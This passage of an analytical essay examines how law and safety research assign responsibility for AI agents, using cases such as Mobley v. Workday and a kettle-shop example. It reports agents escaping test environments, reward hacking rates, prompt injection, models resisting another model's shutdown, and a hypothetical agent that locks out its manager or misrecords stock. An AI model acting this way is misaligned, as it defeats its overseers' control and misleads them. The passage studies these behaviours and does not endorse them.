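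The majority's test suits the fixed 50-cent rule, whose author could think through what it would do. It is harder to apply to a language-model agent, whose developers may never have thought about kettles. Mance's test doesn't have this problem, because it depends on what a person would think of the deal. His test resembles Diamantis's proposal to judge a company by what its employees would have known if they had done the program's work.

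### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and says that all of them rejected him. He claims that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that the anti-discrimination laws cover employers, and that it wasn't the employer.

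In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the discrimination suit *Mobley v. Workday* to continue. The anti-discrimination laws at issue cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley had alleged that employers gave Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which an employer can use to sort applicants by its own criteria. She thought that treating software's decisions differently from people's could make the laws largely ineffective.

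"Agent" here means someone who acts for somebody else, and the agent is Workday, the company. Lin didn't hold that the software was an agent. The software's degree of independence still mattered, because if it had only applied the employer's rules, Workday would have had little part in the decision. The more of the choice a vendor's system makes, the easier it is to say the vendor took part in it. If a similar law applied to prices, the kettle shop's vendor would be in a weaker legal position with the self-learning program than with the fixed rule.

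### The defence that the AI did it

A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They can't defend themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie cites the law as a sign that the people and organisations behind an agent are generally accountable for what it does.

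Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A Californian shop manager couldn't argue that the algorithm, rather than the manager, raised the price, but could argue that nobody had reason to expect a boil-water notice. Because foreseeability remains a defence, AB 316 doesn't close the responsibility gap that Matthias described. It also doesn't divide liability between the vendor and the shop.

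It also leaves companies free to argue the opposite, that an AI system is only a tool and its user is responsible. An insurer sued OpenAI after a woman, relying on advice from ChatGPT, broke a settlement agreement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not independent enough to be giving legal advice reverses Air Canada's, which in effect described a chatbot as too independent for the airline to answer for. Either description can help a company avoid liability, which is a good reason not to decide a case on the description alone.

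### Are these answers inconsistent?

| Case or law | What the court has to settle | Whose act or knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who entered Amazon's computers | Probably the user's |
| *Power Ventures* | Whether the service could carry on after Facebook's warning | The service's |
| *Moffatt* | Who misinformed the customer | The airline's |
| Electronic agents | Who is bound by the contract | The person's who uses the program |
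| *Quoine* | Who knew about the mistake | The programmer's |
| *Mobley* | Who took part in rejecting the applicant | Possibly the vendor's, with the employer's |

Most of these rulings answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other, and their differences usually follow from each law's purpose. Contract law has to let people rely on automated deals, so it doesn't require anyone to have read them. A customer can't check an airline's policies as easily as the airline can, so the airline pays for errors. A ban on discrimination would achieve little if employers could avoid it by hiring a vendor. The CFAA can send people to prison, so judges have good reason to read it narrowly. This fits Floridi and Sanders's view that the purpose of an analysis should determine what one observes.

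The contrast also comes partly from procedure. Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, whereas Amazon had to show that it would probably win. Neither court has made a final decision about who is to blame, so the rulings don't establish that American law blames the vendor for hiring software and the user for shopping software.

*Power Ventures* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* come closest to a real conflict. In both, the same court applied the same statute to a company that helped people use their own accounts against a platform's wishes. The rulings are formally compatible, because the court assumed in the first case what it examined in the second. But if the only important difference is whose computer sends the requests, the court still has to explain why that should matter to a platform that didn't give the company permission.

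Varying answers would also be troubling if they left no one liable. When the Assistant visits a shop its user told it to avoid, there may be no one who had the intent that hacking law requires. Perplexity might still be liable under another law, for example if it had tested the Assistant carelessly, and the Ninth Circuit deliberately left such claims open. But an injured person has to find the right claim and be able to afford to bring it.

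### Agents that leave a test

The European Commission may soon face a case in which nobody asked the system to do what it did. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December.

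The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can therefore ask what a company did to contain an agent without first deciding whether the agent pursued goals of its own. The agent's independence might even count against the company, as evidence of a risk it should have assessed.

The dispute is more likely to be about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer can say that it designed the test as a closed experiment and ran it as one, while the owner of a computer that the agent broke into can say that the test took place in real-world conditions.

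## What each reading implies for AI safety

After an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, its developer has to decide what to fix, whichever law applies. Someone who sees the agent as an extension of the company will ask who designed the test and what pressure they were under, while someone who sees it as pursuing its own goals will ask what the model learned to pursue in training. After the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI took steps that fit both views. It paused some of its reinforcement learning and strengthened its security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

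If the kettle shop replaces its repricing program with a language-model agent that can also order stock and pay refunds, the manager has several things to worry about.

| Danger | What could happen at the shop | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A scammer gets the agent to pay refunds to the wrong account | Checks on who may instruct the agent |
| Concentrated power | The vendor uses its control of a thousand shops' prices to ruin the shops that don't pay it | Competition law, outside audits |
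| Bad incentives | The manager's bonus depends only on profit, so nobody sets a maximum price | Fines, liability, a different bonus |
| Diverging goals | The agent locks the manager out to avoid being switched off | Different training, tests before release, limits on what the agent can change |

In the first three rows, the system does what somebody wants, and the danger comes from who that is or what they want. The extension reading brings these dangers to mind. People who take the agent reading worry about the danger in the last row, which would remain even if everyone at the shop and the vendor were honest and careful.

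A remedy for the risk in one row can make the risk in another worse. A perfectly obedient agent would never lock the manager out, but it would also help the vendor ruin its rivals. People who seek power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper, which an obedient agent would not do. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful orders, but the model then has something like values of its own, and it may misapply them or act on them against a manager who has done nothing wrong.

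Developers can prepare for both readings at once. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews Google's safety report on that model. Google's misuse concern was that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for substantially helping people carry out serious cyberattacks or cause harm with biology. Google also could not rule out that the model was approaching a threshold for undermining human oversight, which is a concern about what the model itself might do.

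Some failures don't fit neatly into either reading. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a product review. A shop's agent may then follow the attacker's instructions, although the shop's manager has not misused it and it has not developed an unintended goal. The safety start-up Gray Swan tests for this in a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

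### Tools instead of agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested avoiding the problem of diverging goals by building AI that gives people advice and leaves them to act. His model was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both tools and agents calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. A tool then explains the result in a form its user can follow, including the likely intermediate effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action.

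If the repricing program had been a tool, it would have told the manager that €90 was the most profitable price for a kettle and waited for a decision. The manager would probably have asked why. *Tools versus agents* gives a more extreme example, in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and it finds two plans, one to cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal, and the other to kill everyone. An agent might carry out the second plan, but a person looking at both would choose the first.

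This safeguard works as long as the user can tell a good plan from a bad one. Users can easily judge a price, but they will struggle with a thousand-step plan for reorganising a supply chain because any readable summary must omit most of it. To summarise it well, the tool would need to identify the side effects its user cares about, and a system that could do this reliably would already have overcome much of what makes agents dangerous.

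*Tools want to become agents* points out another difficulty. If you ask a tool for the best plan that uses the resources you have, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. Despite the title, the tool doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. A manager who asks how to keep 2,000 prices up to date could get the honest answer that the program should post them.

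In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools. Agents are worth more commercially, because a tool needs a person to approve every action, which slows everything down. They should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and how to use their computing time. For example, the self-learning repricing program discovered that customers don't care about 40 cents by trying the higher price. It could never have learned this from the records of a shop that always charged 50 cents less than its rivals. Gwern adds that people can misuse even a safe tool, so Karnofsky's proposal wouldn't remove that danger.

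Researchers in this debate had usually pictured a superintelligent system as a mind pursuing a goal, an idealisation borrowed from models of human decision-makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions this assumption and suggests looking instead at how developers produce AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they make possible. He describes a growing collection of services that could together automate almost any human task, including AI research. Some of these services would be agents, for customers who wanted them, but progress wouldn't depend on building one agent with a grand long-term goal.

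All three were partly right. The first widely used language models were close to Karnofsky's tools because they returned text and left people to act on it. Developers soon ran them in loops and gave them tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book that warns against building superintelligence, explains that the labs do this because customers want it and it makes business sense. This is Gwern's commercial argument, which has held up very well.

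His argument about intelligence has some support too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* notes that many of AI's reasoning gains have come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. But this training usually starts from a model that has already learned a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text, so much of an agent's ability comes from something more like a tool.

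Drexler foresaw that AI research would be automated task by task, as is now happening at the large AI companies. His picture of many separate services fits less well, since a single general model can do a large share of the tasks. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still applies, but as a setting in the software around the model. The manager can let the agent post ordinary prices and require it to ask before charging more than €60.

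### When no single program is at fault

If agents outcompete tools, each company has to delegate more to keep up with its rivals, and the economy may end up in a state that nobody chose. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several such scenarios in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one, companies buy software that advises their managers, and later let it do the managing. Firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer tell whether this production benefits them. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

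In another version, companies automate engineering before management, and the ending is the same. Critch calls a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic* if it would go much the same way whichever agents carried out its parts. In a summary quoted by Oregon State University's AI alignment reading group, he gives wars and economies as relatively obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explains in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles and market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or whether workers have unions, account for such outcomes better than particular firms do.

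A firm whose software really served its shareholders might still destroy their drinking water if the harm fell mostly on other people. Suppose a hundred firms each have a different owner. Each firm can earn an extra €10 million by polluting a river, and its pollution does €15 million of damage, shared equally among all the owners.

One firm pollutes: its owner gains €10 million − €0.15 million = €9.85 million  
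All firms pollute: each owner gains €10 million − €15 million = −€5 million

Software that served each owner faithfully would therefore leave every owner €5 million worse off. Inspections would find every program doing what its owner wanted and every firm well run. Each firm may be a group agent, but the market as a whole probably has no goal that anyone could correct. Charging every firm €15 million for polluting would help. The objection still has some force, because owners can see this too and have reason to ask for such a charge. Critch's story requires that they fail to do so for a long time.

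*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. Employers need staff, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Strikes work because strikers are hard to replace. If AI does most of the work, institutions will no longer depend on people in this way, and people might lose their influence over them, even if they keep all their legal rights and every AI system does as it is told.

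They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to invest in their citizens or listen to them. They also worry that the usual remedies would fail together. Voters can normally restrain companies through the state, but companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to influence both the state and what voters believe.

Much depends on whether votes and property would still give people power once nobody needed their labour. Pensioners offer some hope, since they have considerable political influence without working. But they live in societies that need other people's work, and their children and neighbours expect to be pensioners one day. It is hard to say how far their example would apply to a country where hardly anyone worked.

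Competitive pressure is easy to find. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, called self-improving AI a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenue doesn't support the spending. In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers at the same time and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so it makes sense to ask for rules that bind everyone.

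In July, over 1,300 employees of AI companies had similarly asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, assesses their argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but thinks it is much less clear how far full automation would speed up AI development and what risks it would bring.

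### How much people still steer

AI companies publish some figures on how much work they hand over to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without help, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

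Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

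Delegating tasks to agents can be worthwhile even if they succeed less than half the time. Suppose a team has a hundred tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. It gives them all to agents, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand.

At 23% success: 50 hours of checking + 77 × 3 hours = 281 hours  
At 46% success: 50 hours of checking + 54 × 3 hours = 212 hours

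Doubling the success rate raises the saving from 6% to 29%. Skipping the checks would save far more, but then no one would know which 54 results are wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A team racing a competitor has an incentive to check less, and an ordinary error that it misses can cause an accident.

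AI can write most of a company's code while people still make many of the decisions about it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. Yet agents handled only 11.9% of code changes with very little human involvement in September, up from 7.5% in April. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* says that people had to steer or contribute directly to the other 88% or so. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) adds that people reviewed every change before release.

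The two companies' figures aren't comparable. OpenAI counted tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while DeepMind counted code changes, and one sentence of guidance may have been enough to put a change among the 88%. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its AI research overall. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building AI was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may have been thinking of models released after the report, though he also has an interest in making Google's progress sound exciting.

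These figures seem to favour the extension reading. OpenAI describes the arrangement that way too, saying in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* that people set priorities and judge results, while agents let them pursue more ideas. But this division has become less clear. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae.

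But these figures measure how much help a system needs, not whether it shares its principal's goals. A clerk may be loyal or may be stealing from the till, regardless of how much help they need. Longer unaided tasks do give a system more opportunity to diverge from its principal's goals, because it makes more choices that nobody sees. Finding out whether systems do diverge requires examining what they do during those tasks.

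### Agents that cheat

*Reward hacking* means passing a check without doing the task it was meant to check. Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they did this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan says the rate to aim for is very close to zero because agents meet similar chances many times a day, as TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports. Suppose an agent meets a hundred a day and cheats independently each time with a probability of 0.8%:

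Chance of at least one cheat in a day = 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%

At 4.1%, the chance is 98%. The calculation may overstate the risk if ordinary work offers fewer or weaker temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios do, but a company that runs thousands of agents should expect some cheating even from the best model.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew. Claude does much better than the other two on both tests, but its rate on CheatBench is almost three times its rate on Gray Swan's. So a manager can learn from these tests which model is more likely to cheat, but not how often it will cheat in the shop.

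The definition of cheating also matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating only if it goes outside the scope the model was given or breaks an explicit rule, and none of its evaluations specifically prompted a model to cheat. The institute uses another language model to check the record of each model's reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. Its definition makes it harder to blame cheating on vague instructions. On CheatBench, by contrast, plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, which suggests that some models had not treated an unstated expectation as a rule.

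Someone who takes the agent reading can say that these models pursue a passing score instead of their users' goal. This fits Gray Swan's own explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing checks. Someone who takes the extension reading can reply that people wrote the checks and gave the rewards. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% supports this reply because it suggests that a developer's choices make a very large difference. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that publishing the rates will make companies compete on safety, which is a remedy for bad incentives.

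Agents that work in teams might also learn to cheat from one another. Testing one agent on its own would not reveal this, so the remedy may have to apply to the whole team, for instance by limiting what agents see of one another's work.

Copies of a model can make the same mistakes even when they don't imitate one another. Suppose five agents check every refund, and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same error only once in 100,000 times, but if they share a blind spot, they may all miss it once in ten. The Gradient Institute warns that such a failure can look exactly like genuine agreement, so a manager would see five confident approvals and no sign of a problem.

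### Does it matter whether they mean it?

The word "cheating" implies intent. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against reading human intentions into what AI systems do. They compare research on *scheming*, in which a system secretly and strategically pursues goals its principal doesn't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language.

Summerfield and colleagues see weaknesses in research on AI scheming similar to those in earlier research on ape language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about the water and then the bird. Another chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to produce sentences until his own researchers studied the video recordings and found that he was largely responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield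 and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too much on striking anecdotes, lacks a clear theory of what scheming is, and describes models in language that assumes human-like mental states. They don't claim that AI systems could never scheme, but they ask for clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

One reply is that we can predict harmful behaviour without settling what lies behind it. Researchers quoted in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) gave seven models a simple task and found that all of them took unwanted actions to keep another model from being shut down, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. Nobody had given them a goal or an incentive to do this. The researchers call the behaviour "peer-preservation" but say that the term is descriptive and does not imply consciousness or genuine intent. A company that wants to use these models together needs to know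 how often they do this, whether or not they intend it.

This reply works well as long as conditions stay the same, and counting also answers the complaint about anecdotes. But a rate is a poor guide to a new situation, where the outcome depends on why the system behaved as it did. To explain why, it is enough to know what the behaviour depends on, whether or not conscious intention is involved. One can test this by changing the circumstances.

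Suppose the manager tells the shop's agent to clear the kettles by March. On the last day of February, the stock page shows none left because the agent has recorded the remaining eighty as damaged, but they are still on the shelf. Training may have taught the agent to get the number on the page to zero. It may have read old records in which the staff did the same before every stocktake, or it may have taken "clear the kettles" to mean clearing them from the listings. Under any of these explanations, we would expect it to do the same with the toasters.

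The three explanations differ in what would stop the behaviour. If the agent is pursuing the number, it should behave differently once the manager makes the result depend on a count of the shelves. If it is copying the staff, removing the old records should help. If it misunderstood, a clearer instruction should be enough. The manager can try these changes one at a time on the toasters, without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.
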